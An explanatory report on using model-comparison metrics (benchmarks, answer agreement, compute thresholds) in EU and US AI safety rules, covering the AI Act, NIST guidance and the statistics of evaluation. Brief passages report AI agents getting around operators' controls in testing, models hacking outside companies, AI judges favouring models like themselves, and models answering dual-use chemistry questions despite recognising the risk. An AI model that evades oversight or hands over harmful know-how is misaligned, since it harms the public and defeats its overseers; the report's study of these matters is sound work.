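# Model-comparison metrics as a basis for AI safety evaluation standards

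## What is a model-comparison metric, and what could a regulator use it for?

A model-comparison metric is a number that measures how one AI model compares with another in capabilities, behavior, internal workings, or risk. Developers have published such numbers for years to show that a new model outperforms an old one. Regulators need them because several AI rules, especially in the European Union, depend on comparing models. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Among these, it puts the heaviest duties on models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, so applying the rule requires someone to measure how models compare.

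Developers already use comparisons between models to argue about safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the data sheet for a model Google released in September 2026, bases its conclusion about severe risks on the model's predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google had tested 3.7 Flash under its own safety framework and found that it reached none of the capability levels the framework tracks. It judged that 3.8 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities in those areas and concluded that the new model was unlikely to reach those levels either. That passage gives no figure for the comparison. A separate table gives results from automated tests for content that breaks Google's policies. Compared with 3.7 Flash, the unsafe-output score fell by 0.4 percentage points on text prompts, stayed level on image prompts and rose by 5.4 points across multiple languages. These scores can't support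 a conclusion about weapons or hacking.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, uses a number to support the claim much more directly. Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into one capability index. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run on different models so that their scores can be compared. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 on the index, between its predecessor Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and the company's strongest model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, at 158.3. Anthropic therefore held that its earlier analysis of whether Mythos Preview could automate AI research "bounds the case" for Opus 4.8. It computed the index from 11 evaluations, whereas earlier launches had used 25. It also relied on its staff's daily experience with the model, which it named as the most significant factor in the decision.

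It needed some. In a test of writing attacks on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, with safeguards off, Opus 4.7 produced a full working exploit in 1.2% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. A step of 1.4 points on the general index went together with a sevenfold rise in one dangerous skill. An upper bound from Mythos Preview would still hold here, since that model managed 70.8%. A claim that Opus 4.8 was about as dangerous as Opus 4.7, if it had rested on the index alone, would have missed the jump. (With safeguards on, neither Opus model scored at all.)

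### Five kinds of metric

The numbers in use or under discussion fall into five kinds:

1. A capability score relative to a reference model is the gap between a model's result on some set of tasks and the result of the model chosen for comparison.
2. Agreement in answers is the extent to which two models give the same reply to the same question, whether that reply is right or wrong.
3. Distance between capability profiles is how far apart two models lie when testers rate each of them on several broad abilities separately.
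4. Similarity of internal activations, or representational similarity, is how alike the patterns of numbers inside two models are while both process the same input.
5. The rate of unsafe outputs relative to a reference is how much more or less often a model produces forbidden or harmful content than the comparison model does.

A regulator's choice of metric is limited by its access to the models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that measures of behaviour work even on a model that outsiders can reach only through its developer's online interface, whereas measures of internal similarity need its weights or activations. Measuring agreement in answers requires only a record of each model's answer to each question, but that record is often unavailable. Goel and colleagues urge researchers to release these records alongside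 the usual total scores.

Only the unsafe-output rate directly measures unsafe behavior. A regulator using the other kinds of metric would have to show that they are connected to harm, and they may not be. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. For example, a model could become more likely to deceive its users without any change in its mathematics score.

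### Why equal scores do not mean equal behaviour

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. A capability score puts them level. The totals leave open which 20 questions each model got wrong, and the possibilities lie far apart:

| How the errors fall | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail on the same 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Errors are independent (expected) | 64 | 32 | 4 |
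| Each fails on a different 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

One model could be used to check the other's work. If their errors fall on different questions, the models disagree on 40 questions, which include every mistake either one made. If both fail on the same 20 questions and give the same wrong answers, the checker approves every mistake. A regulator who saw only that each model scored 80% could not tell these two cases apart.

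Raw agreement is not enough to measure how similar two models are, because accurate models often agree simply by being right. Goel and colleagues calculate that two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, compared with at least 25% for two models with 50% accuracy. Two models can also miss the same question with different wrong answers, which an older measure of error overlap counted as agreement. Goel and colleagues' score, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), corrects for both problems.

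### What a regulator could do with the numbers

The first use is to decide which models face stricter rules. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it attaches extra duties to the large-scale, or "systemic", risk specific to them. This test is relative, so an unchanged model can stop meeting it as other models improve. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, released six studies by outside experts on how to put this part of the Act into practice. One of them, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes condensing results from many existing benchmarks into a compact capability measure that could identify models with high-impact capabilities.

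Developers can also use old safety evidence to cover a new model, as Google and Anthropic were doing. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models allows this in Appendix 2 of the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model if, among other conditions, its benchmark scores are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gave the example of a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model together and demonstrates the safety of the large one.

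Comparing a new model with a stronger one that has already been assessed gives a better argument than comparing it with its predecessor, since successors usually improve at something. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash was the less capable model. With either comparison, any flaws in the earlier assessment carry over to the new one. Anthropic's May card rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by its models as very low, but Anthropic later raised the rating to low. Its Risk Report of August 2026 attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

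A third use is detecting when retraining has turned a model into a different product. Developers and their customers retrain models often. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, Commission guidance of July 2025 makes a company that modifies someone else's model its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Applying that test requires a way to measure the change, and Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre to suggest some. Developers run a simpler version of this check on their own models. OpenAI, for example, uses its tests for deceptive behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking mainly to catch regressions.

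Regulators or certifiers could also grade products. The Opus 4.8 card runs to more than 240 pages, and a school or clinic choosing a model will not read it. A grade such as "better than the reference" or "worse than the reference" could summarize the rate of unsafe outputs in a form buyers can use, though they would then depend on whoever chose the reference.

Finally, a regulator could use a model-comparison metric to check whether many models share the same weaknesses. If a bank, its auditor and its regulator all use models that fail on the same inputs, the auditor and regulator will miss the same errors as the bank. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. In their tests, which used models from 2024, Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller model of its own family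 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, although the Llama model had higher accuracy on the multiple-choice version, 51% against 41%. An evaluation that relies on an AI judge can therefore give a model a higher score for resembling the judge. Scoring each model's capability separately would not reveal this similarity, but measuring agreement between the models' answers could.

### The vocabulary of measurement

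Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. According to Google's card, the company's reviewers looked at the outputs behind the worse automated safety scores and judged them overwhelmingly to be either false alarms or not egregious. If they were right, part of the 5.4-point rise came from how the automated scorer classifies outputs rather than from less safe model behavior. A test can also stop distinguishing between models. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 documentation that recent models handled its standard test for disallowed content almost perfectly, so the test was no longer useful for measuring incremental change. Two models that both score 99% on such a test may differ greatly on harder requests.

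Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. On a test of 100 questions, a model whose true success rate is 80% will typically score about four points above or below that by chance. If two such models make independent errors, chance will typically produce a gap of nearly six points between their scores, or about half a point with 10,000 questions. The gap also varies less when the models fail on mostly the same questions, because a harder or easier set of questions then moves both scores together. How far a difference in scores can be trusted therefore depends partly on how much the models' answers agree.

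Comparison also requires that the evaluation stay the same. Google warns that it has improved its automated evaluations and that the new results are not directly comparable with those in earlier model cards. Adding up the changes reported from card to card would not reliably show whether Gemini models had become safer over several years, because the evaluations themselves changed.

The Code of Practice commits its signatories to evaluations with internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can get the same result). Its glossary, in the Future of Life Institute edition, lists ways to show internal validity, such as using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions and keeping test questions out of the training data.

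A threshold is the value at which a measurement has consequences. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). Most comparison metrics have no threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues explain how to measure the distance between an original model and its altered version, but decline to say how much distance makes a new model, which they consider a choice for policy and law. Better measurement can narrow the error on a distance of 0.3, but it cannot determine whether 0.3 should oblige a company to redo its paperwork. A threshold also gives developers a reason to optimize for the number, which tends to make the measure less useful (Goodhart's law).

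### Law, harmonised standard, code and guidance

How much a metric matters depends on the kind of document that contains it. A law binds everyone within its scope. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those providers since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the providers, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

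A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standards body drafts at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to follow it, but once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, those that do are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A metric would therefore have more effect in a harmonised standard than anywhere else except the law itself. These standards are slow to produce, and delays were among the reasons EU legislators gave in 2026 for postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems.

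A code of practice carries less legal weight. Signing the EU's Code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. However, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a company could pass the Code's comparison with a reference model and still have to defend itself under the Act.

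Voluntary guidance has no such legal role. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, for example, says it should not be read as policy "that must be enacted". But a metric suggested in voluntary guidance may later become a requirement for companies, because guidance can form the basis of a formal standard. The UK government wrote its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) partly so that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute could build a global standard on it.

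The term "convergence metric" does not appear at any of these levels. It is a working term, with no legal definition, for a model-comparison metric that someone interprets as evidence that models are alike or becoming alike. Any of the five kinds of metric can be interpreted this way, but the interpretation goes beyond the measurement itself. The closest legal term is the Code's "similar model", which its glossary defines as one assumed to have "materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances" based on the information available to the company. The definition does not give a numerical threshold for "materially".

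## What have standards bodies and regulators decided about measuring AI safety?

Standards bodies have published a good deal on how to test an AI model but very little on what result is good enough. The AI Act's threshold for training computation has legal force, but it doesn't measure how the model behaves. Someone who wants to base a decision on a comparison between models can find official advice on repeat runs and error bars, but has to get the pass mark from another source.

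Most of the advice on measuring AI safety comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency that publishes measurement methods and does not license or ban AI products. Its AI centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, so NIST's newest titles use that term.

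### Running a benchmark: NIST AI 800-2

On 30 January 2026 CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guide as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at developers, organisations that use AI and outside evaluators. The draft has three parts, on choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

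Evaluators who follow the guidance first write down their objective, including whether they care about typical or worst-case behaviour, and then pick benchmarks that fit. They design the procedure around four principles: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. Afterwards they estimate the uncertainty, consider publishing results for each question as well as in total, and qualify their claims. Comparability and performance optimisation conflict when the purpose is to compare models. Identical prompts may suit one model better than the other, but if evaluators tune the prompts for each model, part of any gap between them reflects how much effort went into the tuning.

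Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) mainly objected that the draft concentrates on accuracy and neglects reliability. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents (systems that carry out tasks by using tools) in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. An agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts might fail on the same 30% of tasks every time, in which case its owner can avoid giving it those tasks. Another agent with the same accuracy might fail on different tasks in each run, so its owner can't tell which ones to avoid. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally.

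The researchers called these findings preliminary and noted that they had used few benchmarks. Even so, the findings count against any rule that exempts a new model because it is as accurate as an older one, since the new model could be less consistent. The benchmark can also distort the result. In τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, errors in the answer key made agents that were confident and right look overconfident. Predictability scores improved for almost every agent on a corrected subset of the tasks.

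The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil-rights group, and 17 other organisations argued in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators make their most consequential choice at the start, when they decide what to measure, and that the draft gives too little guidance at that stage on testing for discrimination. NFHA had used the draft to test whether language models that recommend houses steer buyers by race. Staff who checked the raw data by hand found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. They also faced the risk that a supplier would retire the AI model they were using as a judge, which would break the evaluation. A replacement judge might grade differently, so scores from before and after the change could not safely be compared.

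The groups asked NIST for stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending and employment, and for recommended courses of action when a test uncovers harm. Without those recommendations, an evaluator could follow every practice, find that a model discriminates, and still have no official guidance on whether anyone should use it. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. The international network of AI institutes still based its own guide, published in July, on the January draft.

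### Which accuracy? NIST AI 800-3

A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026), covers the statistics of AI evaluation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two meanings of a benchmark score. A score of 80% can mean that the model gets 80% on the benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy) or that it would get about 80% on all the similar questions someone might have asked (generalised accuracy). The best estimate may be the same for both, but the uncertainty around it differs.

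To see why, suppose that a benchmark has $n$ questions and that $p$ is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly on any one attempt. An evaluator asks every question $K$ times. For benchmark accuracy, the only source of error is luck in the model's answers, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{mean}[p(1-p)]}{K}$$

For generalised accuracy, luck also enters through the choice of questions. That adds a term for how much $p$ varies from one question to another:

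$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathrm{mean}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right)$$

Running the test more often shrinks the term with $K$ in it and leaves the other alone. Only more questions can reduce that one.

Take a made-up benchmark of 200 questions. A model always gets half of them right and gets each of the rest right 60% of the time, for 80% overall. The standard error, in percentage points, is then:

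| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Suppose that a second model scores 83% on the same test, again with ten runs per question, and that the questions it struggles with are unrelated to those the first model struggles with. The 95% margin of error on the three-point gap is about two points for benchmark accuracy and more than four for generalised accuracy. An official could defend the claim that the second model is better on this benchmark, but not that it is better at this kind of question. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Regulators will usually care more about generalised accuracy, because the public will ask questions beyond the 200 on the test.

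Evaluators often estimate the uncertainty in both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. NIST found that the resulting interval is valid for generalised accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also recommend a tool that other fields already use, the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and it ties the chance of a right answer to the gap between them:

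$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}$$

An AI model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance with a question of difficulty 2. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from all the answers together. An evaluator can then estimate how the AI model would do on new questions from the same curve, often with a narrower margin of error than plain averaging gives. However, the method requires extra assumptions. If the real difficulties don't follow a bell curve, the narrow margin may be wrong, though the method offers some ways to check for this.

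NIST tried these methods on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the different methods gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, though simple averaging produced the widest intervals and the mixed model the narrowest. The question writers' difficulty ratings did little to predict how hard the questions were for the AI models. Either people and models struggle with different things or the ratings were poor, and in both cases a regulator should hesitate to infer what a model can do from how hard its test looks to humans.

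The mixed model can also separate two kinds of failure that a total score combines. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about small tables of data and the other on whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on any single table problem than on any single logic problem, and more of the variation on the table task lay between questions. The Princeton researchers wanted evaluators to report this distinction, and NIST had shown a way to estimate it a month before the researchers submitted their comment.

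Better statistics can show a regulator how far to trust a science score, but not how dangerous the model is, because none of the three benchmarks measures harm.

### Hidden tests, custom tests and dangerous chemistry

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers have never seen. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, owners of original datasets can submit them with a task attached and learn how leading models perform. Developers can submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same metrics, while NIST keeps the data out of training. AITE is therefore an official programme for producing model-comparison metrics, and keeping the test data secret is one defence against developers who train for the test.

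NIST's AITE platform doesn't yet compare models on safety. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* calls it a voluntary vehicle for safety analysis, but its first three tasks measure competence at analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST urged caution about the early results because the first version has so few datasets and tasks.

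In August NIST published a draft that takes almost the opposite approach. Its TEVV-Athlon framework (test, evaluation, verification and validation) helps an organisation design its own assessment from a set of "events". The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital would get a test suited to its needs, but a regulator comparing the hospital's model with a bank's would have results from two different tests.

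The American work that comes closest to measuring danger concerns "uplift", the help that a model gives people beyond what they could already do. The data company Scale AI worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got around half the questions right, and the best got roughly 67%. Models answered in most cases even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use. Scale had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

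A high DualChem score is hard to interpret as good or bad, because it may describe a model that is useful to a chemistry student or to a poisoner. A score for correct answers also doesn't show how much further a novice would get with the model than with a search engine. Measuring that requires an experiment with people. NIST has begun to write guidance on the subject, and on 24 November 2026 it opened a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February.

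### What the international network agreed on

Nine countries and the European Union belong to a group that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members met in San Diego in December 2025 to seek agreement on automated tests. NIST (2026) reported that their preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the 800-2 draft.

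The resulting guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, appeared in July 2026 and is meant for outside evaluators. It offers a sensible answer to the conflict between comparability and getting the best out of each model. It recommends that evaluators always score answers with the same criteria and graders, but how they prompt the models can depend on the purpose. A prompt that works badly for a model tells them little about what that model is capable of.

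The guide also tells evaluators to use separate questions for adjusting prompts and for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result, but says the absolute numbers of questions matter more than the percentages.

The guide doesn't cover much of what a safety regulator would want to know. The Network left out tests of safeguards and agents, studies of human uplift, assessments of specialised professional skill, and "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also left out how to interpret results, so evaluators can't use the guide to decide which scores are cause for concern. The Network says it may cover some of these areas later.

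The Network gives several reasons why two laboratories that followed the guide might get different numbers for the same model. Companies that host the same model can serve it with materially different capabilities. Answers vary even at "temperature zero", the setting that should remove deliberate randomness. AI judges need checking against human ones. The Network therefore wants evaluators to record the model version, host, code and settings, keep complete logs, and check that their results are broadly in line with scores from the developer or other published evaluations. This comparison helps catch a badly configured model, but it is a weaker test of the developer's honesty or competence, because an evaluator who repeats the developer's mistake will get similar results and see no reason to investigate.

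Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, measured how much one of these choices matters. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions from two benchmarks, one on social bias and one on safety. They asked each question through the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface that developers use, with web search on and off, three times in each condition. With search off, the website's answers were two or three points less accurate on both benchmarks. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to eight points and made the website more accurate than the programming interface on one benchmark. In some conditions, up to 21% of the questions got different answers when the team repeated them.

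These figures come from one model family and multiple-choice questions, so other models may vary more or less. The differences are about as large as those Google reported between Gemini 3.8 Flash and its predecessor, though on different tests. A regulator looking at a gap of that size would need to know that both models had been accessed the same way and with the same tools enabled.

### Formal standards and the law

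The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) supply much of the vocabulary for this guidance. Their 2022 specification TS 5723 defines reliability as an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions, and NIST uses this definition. It can apply to almost any product because it does not specify what is required. NIST is also preparing a "zero draft", an early text for a possible standard on AI testing. The outline, published in 2025, describes a general framework that would help practitioners choose suitable tests for a particular system and would be compatible with ISO/IEC's testing standards.

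European law has the same kind of gap. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no figure. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate their system is and which metrics they used, and the Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to fill in the detail through harmonised standards, which are delayed. Article 15 concerns whether a system is good enough for its purpose, which a provider can answer without mentioning any other model. The Act's comparisons between models appear in its rules for general-purpose AI.

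The Commission has been able to enforce those same rules with fines since August 2026. The AI Office's first formal requests for information are a way to obtain documents, not a finding that a model is unsafe. Officials who read the test reports can use the Code's requirements on validity and reproducibility to object to a badly run test. If a well-run test gives an alarming result, they will need some other basis for saying that the risk is too high.

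The US federal government can also use benchmarks when it buys AI models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, has a platform where officials can try out AI models. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that CAISI agreed to help the GSA choose and interpret benchmarks for the platform, and that the two plan to write checklists that other agencies can adopt. The GSA has separately proposed a contract clause that would let the government test models for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing. A buyer can reject a model without proving that it is dangerous, so a buyer can act on weaker evidence than a regulator can. However, sellers can't tell from such an open-ended list what score they need.

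### Process standards or numerical ones?

A process standard specifies how to test and what to record, while a numerical standard specifies the required result. Nearly everything above is a process standard, with good reason. NIST holds that context is crucial and that how to measure a component can change with the setting in which it operates. A 2% error rate might be acceptable for suggesting films but not for suggesting drug doses. Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve, so a law requiring 90% on a particular test would be useless once every model scored 99%. A rule requiring evaluators to choose a test hard enough to separate the models would still work.

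NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA have issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. They include shutting down the unwanted behaviour and confirming that the agents are contained before letting them resume work. An inspector doesn't need to measure the model to check whether a company took these steps.

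The weakness of a pure process standard is that two companies that test equally carefully and publish thorough reports both comply, even if one finds that its model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests and the other finds 20%.

Taylor (2026), who set up CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, argued in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind what the systems can do. Writing after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta systems had hacked outside companies during tests, he called for consistent verification against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. The Princeton University researchers went further and suggested that reliability thresholds should inform decisions about deployment. They drew on aviation, where an aircraft system must meet a reliability target that depends on how bad its failure would be. Considering severity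 matters because an average can hide the worst cases, and a system that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that fails often but harmlessly.

The case for numerical limits is strong, but they are only as reliable as the measurements behind them. Suppose a regulator bans any model that can correctly answer more than 20% of some class of dangerous questions, and a model scores 15%. If the final test has 200 questions, the 95% margin of error is about five points, so even the top of the range is just under the limit. If an evaluator has used 150 of those questions for tuning, as the Network's rule of thumb would allow, the remaining 50 give a margin of about ten points, and the true figure could well be over the limit. The law would have to say how many questions count, which kind of accuracy it means, how hard the evaluator must try to draw out the skill, and who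 gets the benefit of the doubt when the result is uncertain. NIST and the Network have supplied much of what a legislator would need to settle the technical questions, but who gets the benefit of the doubt is a political choice.

Opinions also differ on whether benchmarks should be public. Taylor wants them to be, so that anyone can check a claim. Scale withheld DualChem's data because, as its head of policy told FedScoop, models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. A regulator could publish the method and some sample questions and withhold the rest, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever holds the unpublished part.

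Much of the appeal of comparison metrics to regulators who have no pass mark is that they can require a new model to be no worse than one already on the market, without naming an acceptable level of risk. But somebody must first have judged the older model acceptable, and under voluntary process standards that judgement falls largely to the company that built it.

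## How can a comparison decide which models face the strictest rules?

The EU AI Act's legal test for placing a general-purpose model in its systemic-risk class is a comparison between models. A model belongs in the class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by reference to the most advanced models. The definition leaves open which models those are, how many there are, and what scale determines whether another model matches them.

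### Two routes and a presumption

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the provision, gives two ways for a model to enter the class. A model qualifies if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

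Officials taking the second route use criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples: the size or quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Some of these have little to do with how capable a model is, so a mediocre model could qualify because it has a vast number of users.

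The presumption at 10^25 training operations belongs to the first route, as a substitute for proof of high-impact capabilities. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The provider can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. (Modified models have their own rule of thumb, one-third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).)

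The compute threshold stays fixed unless someone changes it, even though the definition moves with the frontier. At the current threshold, a model that used 2 × 10^25 operations in 2024 will still exceed it in 2034, when the model may be obsolete. Recital 111 calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability at the time the Act took effect, and says that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it.

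### Training compute as a stand-in

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, which is a large advantage over any test of the finished model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Joint Research Centre, propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, the first main stage of training. They describe two ways to estimate the total compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). A large gap between the two estimates gives an inspector a reason to ask questions. A common rule of thumb for the parameter-based estimate is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and then by six. By this rule, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

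Compute predicts capability only roughly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, accept as a solid empirical trend that performance rises with compute, but add that capability can also depend greatly on the quality of the training data, which a count of operations ignores. They ranked 33 models by benchmark results, and the ranking shows that the 10^25 line includes some less capable models and misses some more capable ones.

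Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR reported in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The law therefore presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Llama 3.1 405B came 13th in the ranking, behind GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, while DeepSeek-V3 came fifth. DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which by the rule of thumb is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Raising the threshold enough to exclude the Llama model would still leave DeepSeek-V3 below it.

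The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worried mainly that the threshold would cover too many models. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute prints with the Code, they say they wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. They accept that a threshold of 10^25 may have been appropriate when it covered a handful of models, but they cite estimates that hundreds will exceed it within a few years. One company can release many models, so hundreds of models need not mean hundreds of providers, but firms nowhere near the frontier would still start to face duties designed for a few of the richest AI companies.

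The chairs suggested raising the threshold, giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, exploring thresholds based on capability, or announcing that enforcement will focus on risks specific to frontier models.

### Has the Commission changed the threshold?

The threshold is still 10^25 in the official text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, and there is no public sign of a change since. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so by a delegated act, without reopening the whole law.

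The Commission has been under pressure to revise the compute threshold for more than a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision along with a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission was due to brief member states in September 2025. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note from February 2026 made a review of the threshold a priority for the year but set aside further work on systemic-risk criteria. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) expected tens of models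 to exceed the threshold in the following months.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that the summer's amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, left the duties on general-purpose models in force. The Commission's power to fine took effect in August with the original number still in place.

### From four test scores to one number

The study by Hobbhahn and colleagues is the most developed suggestion for what could supplement compute. It is an external study, not Commission policy. It offers a way to measure whether one model matches another, but it does not assess whether the method is suitable for classifying models as posing systemic risk.

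The method starts with a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The worked example uses 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options), GPQA-diamond (the hard science questions that NIST also used), MATH-level-5 (mathematics problems at the hardest of five levels) and HumanEval (programming tasks). The full proposal would add parts of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, which test whether a model can do software and machine-learning work as an agent.

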